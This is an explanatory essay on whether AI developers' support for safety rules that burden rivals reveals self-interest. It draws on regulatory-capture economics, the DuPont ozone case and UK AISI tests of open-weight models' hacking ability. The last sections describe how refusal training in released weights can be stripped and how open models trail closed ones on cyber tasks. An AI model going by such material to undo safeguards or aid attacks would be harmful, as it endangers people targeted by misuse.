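# When the burden of an AI rule falls on rivals because the rivals carry the risk

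## What does it mean to ask who pays for an AI rule?

The companies that build the most capable AI models also help write the rules for them. They draft bills, lobby legislators, and endorse or oppose bills written by others. In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, endorsed a safety bill in Massachusetts. A few weeks earlier its rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, had endorsed a stricter version with independent testing every six months, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). These companies usually know more than legislators do about what their models can do, so there is reason to listen to them. But they compete with one another, and a rule that makes models safer can also make a competitor's product more expensive or illegal.

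People often respond to a proposed AI rule by asking who would pay for it. Here, a rule's proposer is a developer that drafts, asks for or publicly backs it, and its incidence is how its cost is divided among the firms it affects. The cost-incidence test treats a proposal as suspect when its cost falls mainly on the proposer's rivals. People seldom name this test, but they often use it or something close to it. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a newspaper essay against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, responded that scepticism "is warranted whenever the head of an incumbent firm calls for more regulation". A year later, after Anthropic declined to sign an industry letter against restricting freely downloadable models, White House adviser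 David Sacks and others accused it of using safety to defend its business model. Amodei denied it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

### Why a firm might want regulation

The suspicion makes sense because regulation can help a firm as well as burden it. Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how in *Raising Rivals' Costs*. A firm does better against high-cost competitors than against low-cost ones, because when rivals' costs go up they cut output, and the firm can raise its price or take a larger share of the market. It can gain without driving anyone out of business, and without losing money first, as it would if it tried to ruin its rivals by underpricing them. The paper's example is an industry-wide wage contract in American coal mining, which raised everybody's wages but hurt small, labour-intensive mines more than large,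 mechanised ones.

A firm that sells *x* units at price *p*, with average cost *AC*, earns (*p* − *AC*)*x*. If *x* stays fixed, a rule that raises the market price by Δ*p* and the firm's average cost by Δ*AC* makes the firm better off whenever Δ*p* is larger than Δ*AC*. How far the price rises depends on how much the rule adds to the rivals' marginal cost, meaning the cost of one more unit, and on how customers respond to a higher price. If customers would stop buying at the slightest increase, the price cannot rise and the firm has nothing to gain.

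A firm that wants such a rule still has to get it passed, which is easier with allies who have better motives. The standard example comes from *Bootleggers and Baptists*, which the economist Bruce Yandle published in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. It describes two groups that support laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists object to drink, while bootleggers sell it illegally and would like the legal sellers shut. The two groups need not conspire or even speak, but they want slightly different things. Yandle's 1999 restatement, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, finds this difference in the details of a rule, since a Baptist might favour a ban on Sunday drinking, whereas a bootlegger wants only a ban on Sunday selling.

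The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied both ideas to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and the established developers as the bootleggers. It fears regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation to its own advantage. This application is plausible because the leading developers face hard competition and falling prices, but it is still an argument about incentives. Writing about regulation in general, Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984) conceded in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* that there was little decisive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained environmental or drug-safety law, and that market failure often explained the same law equally well.

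### Why the test is attractive

People reasonably give more weight to a statement when the speaker stands to lose something by it. Students of international relations call such statements costly signals. A 2023 brief on AI from CSET, a Georgetown research centre, defined these signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender if it backs down or fails to follow through. Some burden the sender from the start, and the brief's examples of these include licensing and registration requirements for AI algorithms. A company that asks for a licensing regime seems to be sending a costly signal if it will bear the burden itself, but not if only its competitors will.

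American courts rely on a similar intuition. Hearsay is normally inadmissible, but Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3), reprinted in a Lewis & Clark Law School student reading, makes an exception for certain statements against the speaker's own interest. The statement must be so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interest that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. The exception gives credence to people who speak against their interest, but it does not oblige a court to disbelieve everyone else, and users of the cost-incidence test tend to forget this limit.

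The test is also practical, because a legislator can see whose costs would go up by knowing roughly how the companies make their money. Judging directly whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon takes expertise and probably access to the model. R Street Institute emphasizes this gap in knowledge, which leaves lawmakers dependent on the industry's own experts when they write the rules. Looking at who would bear the costs gives lawmakers a way to discount advice they cannot check.

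### Coverage and cost

Working out who bears the burden of a rule takes more than reading the list of firms in a bill. The example below uses two terms. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer need not publish the training data or code, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface its developer controls.

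Suppose a law requires every AI developer to be able to cut off any user within a day of a warning that the user is planning an attack. Two developers, Ash and Birch, sell access to closed models and already ban accounts, so the law adds no burden for them. A third, Cedar, publishes its weights, and copies of its model are on thousands of computers it cannot reach. Cedar can obey the law only by giving up publication. The law covers all three developers, but the entire burden falls on Cedar. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) describes this pattern when it says that a regulation may be very inexpensive for the firm behind it "even as competitors' compliance costs skyrocket".

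If the law instead requires a set of safety tests before release, and Ash and Cedar already run those tests but Birch does not, Birch bears all of the new cost, even though it runs a closed model just as Ash does. Who bears the cost therefore depends on what each firm was already doing, as well as on what kind of firm it is. A law can also burden firms it never mentions. A ban on selling advanced chips to a country binds the chip sellers, but developers there who can no longer buy the chips bear much of the burden.

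### Two errors

Someone applying the cost-incidence test can wrongly clear a self-serving rule on the grounds that it also binds its proposer. Suppose a licensing rule raises the leading firm's average cost by $1 a unit and its rivals' costs by much more, and the market price rises by $3. The leader pays for compliance too, but it earns $2 more on each unit if its sales hold.

Salop and his colleagues model a stranger case, in which a group of producers owns both the cheapest and the most expensive capacity in an industry, with its rivals' capacity in between. The most expensive capacity sets the market price, so a rule that adds cost to that capacity alone raises the price, and the group collects the increase on all its cheap output. The group bears all the compliance costs, but in the model it still prefers this rule to one that raises its rivals' costs. Someone who looked only at who pays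 would therefore think the proposal public-spirited.

Hviid and Olczak show in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that a firm can also profit, over a certain range, from raising its rivals' fixed costs, which don't grow with output. This matters for AI because a safety evaluation costs about as much for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million, so a larger developer can spread that cost over more users.

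The opposite error, and the one at issue here, is to condemn a sound rule because it binds others. This error is easy to make because a law requiring a precaution costs least for the firms that already take it, whatever their motives. If Ash has spent years testing its models and now asks that Birch do the same, nearly all the new cost falls on Birch, because Birch has not been testing. Ash then fails the cost-incidence test because it already takes the precaution it proposes. To pass, it would have to drop its tests before making the proposal, or propose only precautions it had so far neglected. Platformer's newsletter article *The case for a little AI regulation* (November 2023) made the general point, during an earlier round of the same dispute, that some safety rules are attempts at capture but others are not.

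The error matters only if competitors sometimes differ in how much danger they create. Three traits often come up as reasons to think they do.

One trait is the release of weights. In a July 2026 statement from Anthropic, Amodei argues that developers find it very hard to build lasting guardrails into an open-weight model or to monitor its use, and that nobody can recall the weights once they are released. Supporters of open models accept much of this description but draw the opposite conclusion, because it also means that no single company decides who may use the model. Another trait is weak security, since closed models can be stolen. The July 2026 industry letter, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Open letters about AI development*, rested part of its case on the fact that attackers can breach closed models too. The last trait is a lack of safety testing, which means the developer does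 not know what it is about to release.

Only the release of weights separates open developers from closed ones. Either kind of company, including the proposer's own, can have poor security or missing tests. The claim that any of the three creates risk needs evidence. Even an interested party may admit this, as Amodei did when he wrote that testing should settle whether open models pose a greater risk and that nobody should decide this in advance.

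### Following the danger or following the rival

If both honest and dishonest rules can produce a lopsided burden, it is useful to examine what the burden depends on. A risk-targeted rule burdens developers according to the danger they create, so a developer who lowers the danger sheds the burden. A rival-targeted rule burdens competitors for who they are, or for some trait that stands in for their identity, regardless of the danger they create.

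Yandle's favourite example from the 1970s shows the difference. The US Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required every newly built coal-fired power station to install costly scrubbers, which strip sulphur from smoke. This applied even to stations that had already reduced the danger by burning low-sulphur coal from the western states. Producers of high-sulphur coal in the east welcomed the rule because it took away much of the value of their competitors' main advantage, and most environmental groups welcomed it too. A limit on the sulphur leaving the chimney might well have put most of the cost on the eastern producers instead, and they could have complained, correctly, that it fell on them and spared their rivals. But a station could have met that limit with cleaner coal, a scrubber or some new method.

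### Whether the proposer is sincere and whether the rule is good

Arguments about who bears the burden of an AI rule tend to combine two separate questions. The first is whether the company proposing the rule believes what it says about the danger and wants the rule for that reason. The second is whether the rule would reduce a real danger at a reasonable cost. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. R Street Institute grants that many safety advocates are "undoubtedly sincere" but opposes the rules they want because it expects those rules to entrench the incumbents. Salop and his colleagues pointed out that a single regulation may make consumers better off and also enrich a group of producers, so showing that a company stands to profit does not settle whether the public would benefit too.

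The two questions also call for different evidence. For sincerity, *Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests looking up what people said in public before they had a profit to protect, and checking whether their views changed when their interests did. It also recommends applying the same suspicion to companies that oppose a rule, since avoiding regulation is worth money too. That seems right, and it somewhat weakens the cost-incidence test as people commonly use it, applied to only one side. Evidence about a rule's merit concerns models, attackers and costs, and most of it would be the same if a charity had proposed the rule.

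The proposer's sincerity bears on a rule's merit only when outsiders can't check the alleged danger for themselves, which is often the case in AI. If the only people who have seen the worrying test results work for the company that wants the rule, the company's honesty is part of the evidence for the danger, and it is fair to start by asking what the company stands to gain.

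## How much does a lopsided burden reveal about motive?

The economist George Stigler, whose 1971 article on regulation shaped much of the later research on capture, thought a lopsided burden revealed nearly everything about motive. In a 1975 note, quoted in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss 2014), he told researchers to work out who gains from a policy, who loses and by how much, and to infer its purpose from that. He distrusted announced goals and wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". On this view, a legislator who learns that an AI rule would burden the proposer's rivals can conclude that this is the rule's purpose.

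Many researchers followed this advice. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed that they liked the cost of compliance because it kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss object that the limits might have survived because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public supported them. Viscusi may still have been right about the limits, but their survival fits all three explanations.

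### Measuring who gained from safety and pollution rules

Bartel and Thomas (1985), in *Predation through Regulation*, quantified this kind of argument. They studied American manufacturing from 1974 to 1978 and two federal agencies, OSHA, which regulates workplace safety, and the EPA, which regulates pollution. Their data consisted of about 600 yearly observations of narrowly defined industries. They measured the cost of the EPA's rules using census figures on what each industry spent running its pollution controls. Nobody had good figures for the cost of OSHA's rules, so they used the fines OSHA imposed for safety violations in the 22 states where it enforced the rules itself.

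They then examined whether regulation went with different pay and profits in different kinds of industry. In the equation for pay, they estimated the effect of a unit of regulation as

−12.39 + 0.0345 × (average workplace size) + 0.0917 × (% unionised) + 0.1526 × (% of jobs in the Frostbelt),

where the Frostbelt means the Northeast and Midwest. The first number is the direct cost, and the other terms measure how far size, unions and location offset it. In an industry with average values for all three, the total comes to about +2, so more regulation went with slightly higher pay. If the same industry had no jobs in the Frostbelt, the total would be about −4.5. Moving from the lowest Frostbelt share to the highest was worth 5.4% of pay, and moving from no union coverage to the highest level was worth 12.8% of the return on assets. Bartel and Thomas concluded that large, unionised northern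 firms were gaining at the expense of small, non-union southern and western ones. That goes a little beyond their data, which compared whole industries and did not follow individual firms.

Their explanation of how such gains arise is probably more useful here than their estimates. A compliance asymmetry exists when the authorities enforce a rule evenly but one firm pays more per unit of output to obey it. Small firms may pay more because they spread fixed costs over less output. Non-union firms may pay more because unions have already pushed their competitors to adopt safer practices, so a safety rule mainly makes the non-union firms catch up. Ash and Birch, the invented developers, are in the same situation because only one of them already ran safety tests. An enforcement asymmetry exists when the authorities enforce a rule more strictly against some firms than others. Bartel and Thomas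 also include standards that are themselves stricter for some plants, such as the EPA's tougher requirements for new plants and for plants in places with clean air.

The Frostbelt advantage deserves more suspicion than the advantage of unionised firms. The unionised firms' advantage is roughly what one would expect from a rule that was sincerely meant to improve safety and did so. The Frostbelt advantage is harder to explain that way, because northern plants tended to be older and smaller, so uniform enforcement should have cost them more. If they gained anyway, the standards or the inspectors were probably more lenient towards them. But Bartel and Thomas acknowledged that their method could not determine how much each asymmetry contributed overall.

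Even when enforcement is uneven, the cause can be innocent. For example, an agency that focuses on where the danger is greatest will burden some firms more than others. Bartel and Thomas found that OSHA carried out more inspections per worker in industries with small workplaces, after allowing for injuries and complaints. This may be partly because one inspection of a large plant covers more workers. In the same calculation, they found that inspections also rose with the number of workdays lost to injury. Gray (1986), in *The Impact of OSHA and EPA Regulation on Productivity*, found that both agencies concentrated on industries that were doing badly by the regulations' own goals.

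Bartel and Thomas used the word "predation" for conduct that damages competitors, benefits the predator and harms consumers. They conceded that their case for harm to consumers was incomplete, because they had not weighed the rules' overall benefits against their costs. They relied on other research that had found the benefits small. In an earlier paper, *OSHA Enforcement, Industrial Compliance and Workplace Injuries* (1982), they had found that inspections reduced injuries only slightly, as 10% more inspections went with about 0.4% fewer lost workdays. Gray found no significant benefit.

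They took a harder position in the final version, published in 1987, where they anticipated and explicitly rejected the reply that the uneven effects were "innocent by-products" of the pursuit of safety and clean air. They gave two reasons, which Carpenter and Moss reprint. One was that the agencies had unnecessarily worsened the uneven effects, or even created them artificially, for political purposes. The other was that Congress had shown no interest in reform despite mounting evidence that the agencies were inefficient. The first is the right sort of evidence, because a burden that adds nothing to safety needs some other explanation. The second is weak, because Congress fails to reform many things that nobody has captured.

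### Someone always wins

The economist Roger Noll identified a more general problem with Stigler's method. Any regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is virtually certain to find some. Noll called this a danger of tautology. If a researcher can find such winners for almost any rule, finding them does not help distinguish captured rules from the rest.

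This applies to AI rules with little adjustment. A rule that restricts open-weight models helps the companies that sell closed ones, while leaving open-weight models unrestricted helps the companies that release them or build products on them. Someone who applies Stigler's method will find an interested party behind either outcome.

Carpenter and Moss therefore ask for much more before anyone diagnoses capture. They define it as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards an industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". To show it, a critic should do three things:

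- offer a defeasible model of the public interest, meaning an account of what the rule ought to achieve that is specific enough for others to show it wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that public interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry intended the move and acted on the intention, effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

A motive alone does not meet the last requirement. Carpenter and Moss compare it to a case in which neighbours heard the victim quarrelling with his son a few days before the murder. The police have good reason to talk to the son, but no court would convict him on the quarrel alone.

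This is a demanding standard, and they accept that it will miss some real cases. Companies seldom write down that they want a rule in order to hurt a competitor. Even the case they think comes closest, the regulation of American airline routes, lacks firm proof that the airlines' own actions caused the shift. A legislator with a vote next week can't wait for such evidence. But the standard shows what is missing from an argument that goes straight from "this rule hurts open developers" to "this is capture".

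Carpenter and Moss also distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the industry's influence does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new regime. Under weak capture, the influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains on balance. In a footnote they add that even a regulation motivated wholly by service to an industry could count as weakly captured, because the distinction depends on how well the rule serves the public. So proof that a proposer had selfish motives would not settle whether to repeal, amend or keep the rule. Capture can also lead to less regulation, when firms weaken or block rules that the public needs. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture.

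### How a neutral regulator can favour established firms

Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, went further and modelled a world in which no firm has political influence, to see whether large firms would still have an advantage. The regulator in his model decides when to approve new products, and his running example is the US Food and Drug Administration.

Each drug has a danger, μ, which is the number of people it would harm over a given period. The regulator doesn't know μ for a new drug. It knows only that dangers vary from drug to drug with mean *m* and variance *s*. Trials reveal the harm gradually and with random noise, whose variance per unit of time is σ². After trials of length *t*, the regulator's remaining uncertainty about the drug is

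*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/*s* + *t*/σ²),

which shrinks as the trials continue.

Approval benefits the regulator according to how many patients want the drug and how well they organise. In the basic model, this benefit is the same whichever firm makes the drug. Approval also damages the regulator's reputation in proportion to the danger, and a later recall cannot repair it. Because a mistake is permanent and waiting brings information, the regulator does best to hold off even after the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. It approves only when its estimate of the danger drops to a barrier below the break-even point. The barrier starts low, because the regulator is very uncertain at first, and rises towards break-even as *S*(*t*) falls.

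Carpenter then supposes that firms differ in how carefully they make their products. A drug's danger now depends partly on the drug and partly on the firm, and the regulator learns about the firm from each drug it submits. When a familiar firm submits another drug, the regulator begins with less uncertainty. The barrier therefore starts higher, and the estimated danger reaches it sooner. Large firms submit more drugs, so on average they get faster approvals. Even a familiar firm with a somewhat worse than average safety record can get approval before an unknown firm whose drug has identical trial results, provided the record is not too bad and approval comes early in the review.

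A different mechanism favours whoever enters a market first. Suppose, with invented figures, that two drugs for the same disease would each cure 60% of the patients who took them. Out of 100 patients, the first drug can cure 60, and the second can then cure only 24 of the remaining 40. Patients press harder for the first drug, so a regulator that responds to patients approves it faster. Large firms can more easily afford to enter new markets early, so they benefit more often. Delay also hurts small companies more than large ones, because a small company may have no income from other products while it waits.

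Carpenter concludes that "Stigler was wrong" about what such advantages prove. He doesn't conclude that capture is rare, and in his model political clout increases the advantage of early entry. He also takes the flow of new products as given, though real firms choose what to submit partly by guessing what the regulator will accept. Still, he shows how to tell the two explanations apart. If familiarity is the cause, the advantage of large firms should shrink or disappear when researchers compare firms with equal numbers of past submissions. If patients' demands are the cause, the advantage of early entry should depend on how well patients organise, not on how well producers do.

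An agency that licensed AI models would presumably find it easier to judge a developer whose last five models it had already examined, so a newcomer would wait longer even if nobody had lobbied for the delay. An established developer might foresee this and support licensing for that reason, but the newcomer's longer wait is poor evidence that the developer did.

### An invented calculation

Bayes' rule shows how far a lopsided burden should move someone who is unsure about a proposer's motive. All the numbers here are invented. Call a proposer strategic if it wants a rule because the rule hurts competitors, and sincere if it wants the rule for safety. Start at even odds between the two, and suppose that a strategic proposer's rule falls mainly on rivals with a chance of 0.9. If *b* is the chance that a sincere proposer's rule does the same, then after seeing a rule that falls on rivals, the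 probability that the proposer is strategic is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × *b*).

If the rivals are no more dangerous than the proposer, a sincere rule will fall mainly on them only occasionally, say with *b* = 0.3. Seeing a lopsided burden then raises the probability that the proposer is strategic from 50% to 75%. If the rivals carry the risk, a sincere rule will usually fall mainly on them. With *b* = 0.8, seeing the same burden raises the probability only to about 53%.

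A lopsided rule is fairly good evidence of a strategic motive in the first case, because a strategic proposer is three times as likely as a sincere one to produce it. It is almost no evidence in the second case, where a strategic proposer is barely more likely to do so. The same calculation applies to people who already distrust the company. Someone who starts out 80% sure the company's motive is strategic ends up 92% sure in the first case and 82% sure in the second. They may be right to stay suspicious, but in the second case nearly all their suspicion comes from what they already believed.

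With the same numbers, a strategic proposer has a 0.1 chance of offering a rule that falls mainly on itself, while a sincere one has a chance of 0.7 or 0.2. Seeing such a rule lowers the probability that the proposer is strategic to about 13% if the sincere proposer's chance is 0.7, and to about 33% if it is 0.2. So a proposal against interest is evidence of sincerity even when a proposal in line with interest is almost no evidence of a strategic motive. The hearsay exception for statements against interest follows similar reasoning.

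The value of *b* depends on whether rivals create a distinct risk, which is a question about models, attackers and security. Relying on the proposer's word for this would make the argument circular. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely should use the average, *b* = 0.55, which gives 62%.

The calculation is also crude because it sorts proposers into two types, when a company can both believe in a danger and expect to profit from a rule against it.

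### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont seems to have been in that position. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, air conditioners, aerosol cans and foam, and DuPont had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make them. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, and meanwhile campaigned against restrictions. In 1986 it began supporting an international limit. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, writes that this broke the industry's united front, and that many observers suspected DuPont of trying to create and capture a new market. In September 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half. The following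 March, DuPont announced that it would stop making them.

*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) explains what DuPont stood to gain. American restrictions on aerosols had left the industry with too much capacity, and CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. The industry expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill and capital to make them. Customers would not pay such prices while they could legally buy cheap CFCs, so the new market depended on government action. The main losers would be small producers, especially in developing countries. A legislator who applied the cost-incidence test in 1986 would have had good reason to reject DuPont's advice.

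That would have been a serious mistake, because the hazard was real. In 1987 aircraft measurements over Antarctica provided strong evidence that chlorine compounds were destroying ozone there, and in 1988 a scientific panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere too. Dugoua (2021) reports in *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* that the production and use of CFCs fell by more than 80% within a decade of the protocol. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the original agreement was not a case of capture. A critic could probably show that DuPont acted in its own interest, but not that it moved policy away from the public interest.

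How much DuPont gained is still disputed. One popular story is that it already had a substitute and used the treaty to beat its European competitors. Some evidence suggests DuPont had a head start. Dialogue Earth reports that it patented a way to make HFC-134a, the leading alternative, in 1980, and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the protocol. In 1988 the head of its CFC division spoke of "a billion-pound market". According to Falkner, DuPont spent about $70 million on substitutes in the second half of the 1970s.

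Edward Parson, who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks the story of a secret breakthrough is wrong. In a reply that Grist (2011) printed in full, he says that DuPont reported in 1979 that alternatives would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and need ten years of research. DuPont stopped that research soon afterwards, when the threat of regulation faded, and had nothing new to report in 1986. It and other American producers had cautiously accepted something like a freeze on emissions, and they protested loudly when the negotiators moved towards 50% cuts. By Parson's account, the important breakthroughs began in early 1988, and the threat of regulation had motivated the work. He traces the story to a 1993 paper based on interviews with executives at ICI, DuPont's British competitor.

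Dugoua tested the story by tracking 14 candidate substitutes in American patents and comparing them with molecules that had similar industrial uses but no connection with ozone. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, patents should have jumped as soon as governments signed the protocol. Instead, they rose gradually, to about 400% more than before, relative to the comparison group. A second statistical method gave a rise of about 135%. Her data cover the whole industry, so they can't rule out that one company was hiding an invention, but she argues that competition made it risky for any firm to delay a patent. The 1980 patent fits her account well enough. Chemists had known the candidate molecules for decades, and the hard part was making them safely and adapting them to many uses. DuPont probably had a lead in research but no finished product.

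DuPont also made less from the change than it had hoped. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, or stopped cleaning them at all, which undercut the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the windfall from the rising price of scarce CFCs. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that still did some damage to ozone and with which DuPont had planned to meet up to 40% of future demand. The electronics firms could avoid both CFCs and DuPont's replacements because the protocol restricted a harmful substance without requiring anyone to buy a particular alternative. DuPont's hope of profit was therefore a reason to watch the details of the rules, and governments could accept the company's support while taking back some of its gains.

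### Evidence that still bears on motive

If who bears a rule's burden reveals so little about motive, we have to rely more on other evidence. That evidence is useful to the extent that sincere and strategic proposers would behave differently, and DuPont's record shows both how it helps and what its limits are.

The LessWrong essay on reverse capture suggested looking at what a company said before it had a commercial interest in the rule. DuPont made its promise in the mid-1970s, when CFCs were a growing business, and kept it in 1988, which counts in its favour. But a conditional promise is easy to make when the condition may never be met, and DuPont did not continue its research on substitutes after 1980, as a company preparing to keep the promise might have. Its change of position in 1986 is harder to interpret, because the discovery of the ozone hole a year earlier had given it a new scientific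 reason to act when poor profits already gave it a commercial one. In 1986 its own scientists modelled the effects of growing CFC production and predicted significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Internal work of this kind is some of the best evidence of what a company believes, though outsiders often see it only years later.

An AI developer that warned about freely released weights before it had a closed model to sell deserves more trust on this point than one that began warning only afterwards. But a later change of mind doesn't prove bad faith if models had become more dangerous in the meantime.

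The costs a proposer accepts, minus what it expects to gain, are also evidence of its motive. DuPont later told Congress that it had voluntarily committed to ending CFC production, on the basis of the science, more than two years before governments agreed to do the same. That is true, but DuPont expected to sell the replacements. Its reaction to proposals that threatened its own plans is more revealing. When environmental groups sought a ban on many HCFCs, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could replace them in the near term. In January 1990, according to the Cry Wolf Project, it testified that bringing the end of CFCs forward to July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption". Yet in 1991 its executives encouraged the EPA to speed up the timetable, and DuPont accepted regulation of the most damaging HCFCs. DuPont seems to have come to believe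 in the danger while also wanting to profit from removing it.

For an AI rule, the equivalent is to see how the proposer responds when someone applies its argument to its own products. If Ash wants Birch to run safety tests because untested models are dangerous, Ash should also accept tests it has not yet run itself, provided they address the same danger. Support for a rule that requires only what Ash already does is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it demands less of Ash.

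Legislators can also test Ash's motive by offering a remedy that removes the danger without burdening its rivals. Suppose they propose a public laboratory that would test Birch's models thoroughly and for free. If Ash is sincere, it gets what it asked for, but if it wanted an advantage over Birch, it has a reason to object. A refusal isn't conclusive, because Ash might honestly doubt that the laboratory would be any good. It is stronger evidence if Ash has already said what kind of testing would satisfy it.

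In the ozone negotiations, developing countries said they could not give up CFCs without money and access to the technology for substitutes. In 1990 governments created a fund for them but rejected mandatory licensing of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe note that this rejection protected the interests of DuPont and the other large producers. A producer that voluntarily licenses its substitutes at a low price helps to remove the hazard and gives up part of the market that the ban created. A company interested only in that market would have little reason to do this.

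## Do developers who release model weights create a distinct risk?

The one number missing from the calculation above is *b*, the chance that a sincere proposer's rule would fall mainly on its rivals. For rules about open-weight models, *b* depends on how dangerous the released models are to begin with and how much more dangerous releasing the weights makes them.

### What a developer gives up

Every request to a closed model passes through the developer's computers. The developer can record it, screen it with a classifier (a second program that looks for dangerous requests), and ban users who keep asking for help with an attack. If users find a way round the safeguards, the developer can block it for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model if it turns out to be more dangerous than anyone realised.

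A developer who publishes the weights loses these powers over every copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, calls the loss permanent in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). People can pass the model on and run it on private machines where nobody else sees what they ask. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but people who have the weights can undo that training quickly and cheaply. For this reason, CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, treats its refusal results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse that open model.

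The developer still has a few weaker controls. It can stop offering downloads, which slows the spread, or release a safer model that makes the old one obsolete, as AISI suggests in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. It can also attach a licence, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3, a model it announced in July 2026. According to TechInformed, certain businesses that sell access to K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the licence exempts internal use from this requirement. These terms protect Moonshot's revenue but would do little to stop a criminal from running the model in private.

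Hosting companies may have more influence. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so few people can run it at home. Most will probably rent access from a company that could monitor them. But a user banned by one host can try another, and a well-funded group can rent its own servers.

A developer that releases its model's weights gives up options that a closed developer keeps, but the closed developer may not use them. If it never looks at its records, its ability to monitor adds very little safety. Someone may also steal a closed model's weights, and the developer would then have no more control over that copy than if it had released the weights itself.

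### Expected harm

It helps to break the expected harm from a model's misuse, *H*, into parts:

*H* = *C* × (1 − *s*) × *R* × *T* − *D*.

*C*, for capability, is the average harm that one attempt at misuse would do if no safeguard stopped it, beyond what the attacker could have done without the model. Safeguards stop a share *s* of attempts. *R*, for reach, is the number of attempts per month. *T*, for permanence, is the number of months for which attackers can get the model and still find it useful. *D* is the harm that defenders prevent by using the same model, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers find them.

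Release lowers *s* and raises *T*. It usually raises *R* as well, because nobody can refuse a user an account. *C* may rise a little if attackers train the model further for their own purposes. So any given model is more dangerous open than closed unless *D* rises enough to offset these changes. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay in favour of openness, accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an otherwise identical closed one. In practice, though, the closed models people can use have generally been more capable than the open ones.

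In this invented example, either an open or a closed model could cause more harm, depending on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Suppose the closed model has capability *C* = 10 and the open one has *C* = 2. Each attracts 100 attempts at misuse a month, and neither helps defenders. The closed model's safeguards stop 90% of attempts, and its developer retires it after 12 months. The open model's safeguards stop none, and it stays useful to attackers for 24 months. The closed model then causes 10 × 0.1 × 100 × 12 = 1,200 units of harm, and the open model causes 2 × 1 × 100 × 24 = 4,800, four times as much with a fifth of the capability. If the closed model's safeguards stopped only 60% of attempts, the two would cause equal harm. If they stopped fewer than that, the closed model would cause more.

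### How far open models trail closed ones

The best public measurements of capability concern hacking. In its July study, AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from its competitor DeepSeek. It then looked for earlier closed models with similar results and counted the months between the release dates.

One part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The tasks had four levels of difficulty, from 18 that a technically minded novice could solve to 8 that usually need an expert with ten or more years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well at every level as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched a closed model released five months earlier.

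The other part used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with built-in vulnerabilities. In one called "The Last Ones", an attacker who already has a foothold in a company's network must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates this would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out a little under seven months earlier.

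AISI estimated from these results that the gap was 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for the open models it had tested internally through most of 2025. That estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's model, which did worse on the simulated network than a seven-month-old closed model that had not been among the best at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

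Open models were also cheaper to run, which affects how widely attackers can use them. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Claude, and so may not mind using a weaker model.

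AISI sees the gap as preparation time, a few months in which defenders who can use the best closed models can fix their systems before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. But the length of the gap doesn't show how much more dangerous models become in that time. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The July study did not establish whether open models would follow on the same schedule.

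### The assessment of Kimi K3

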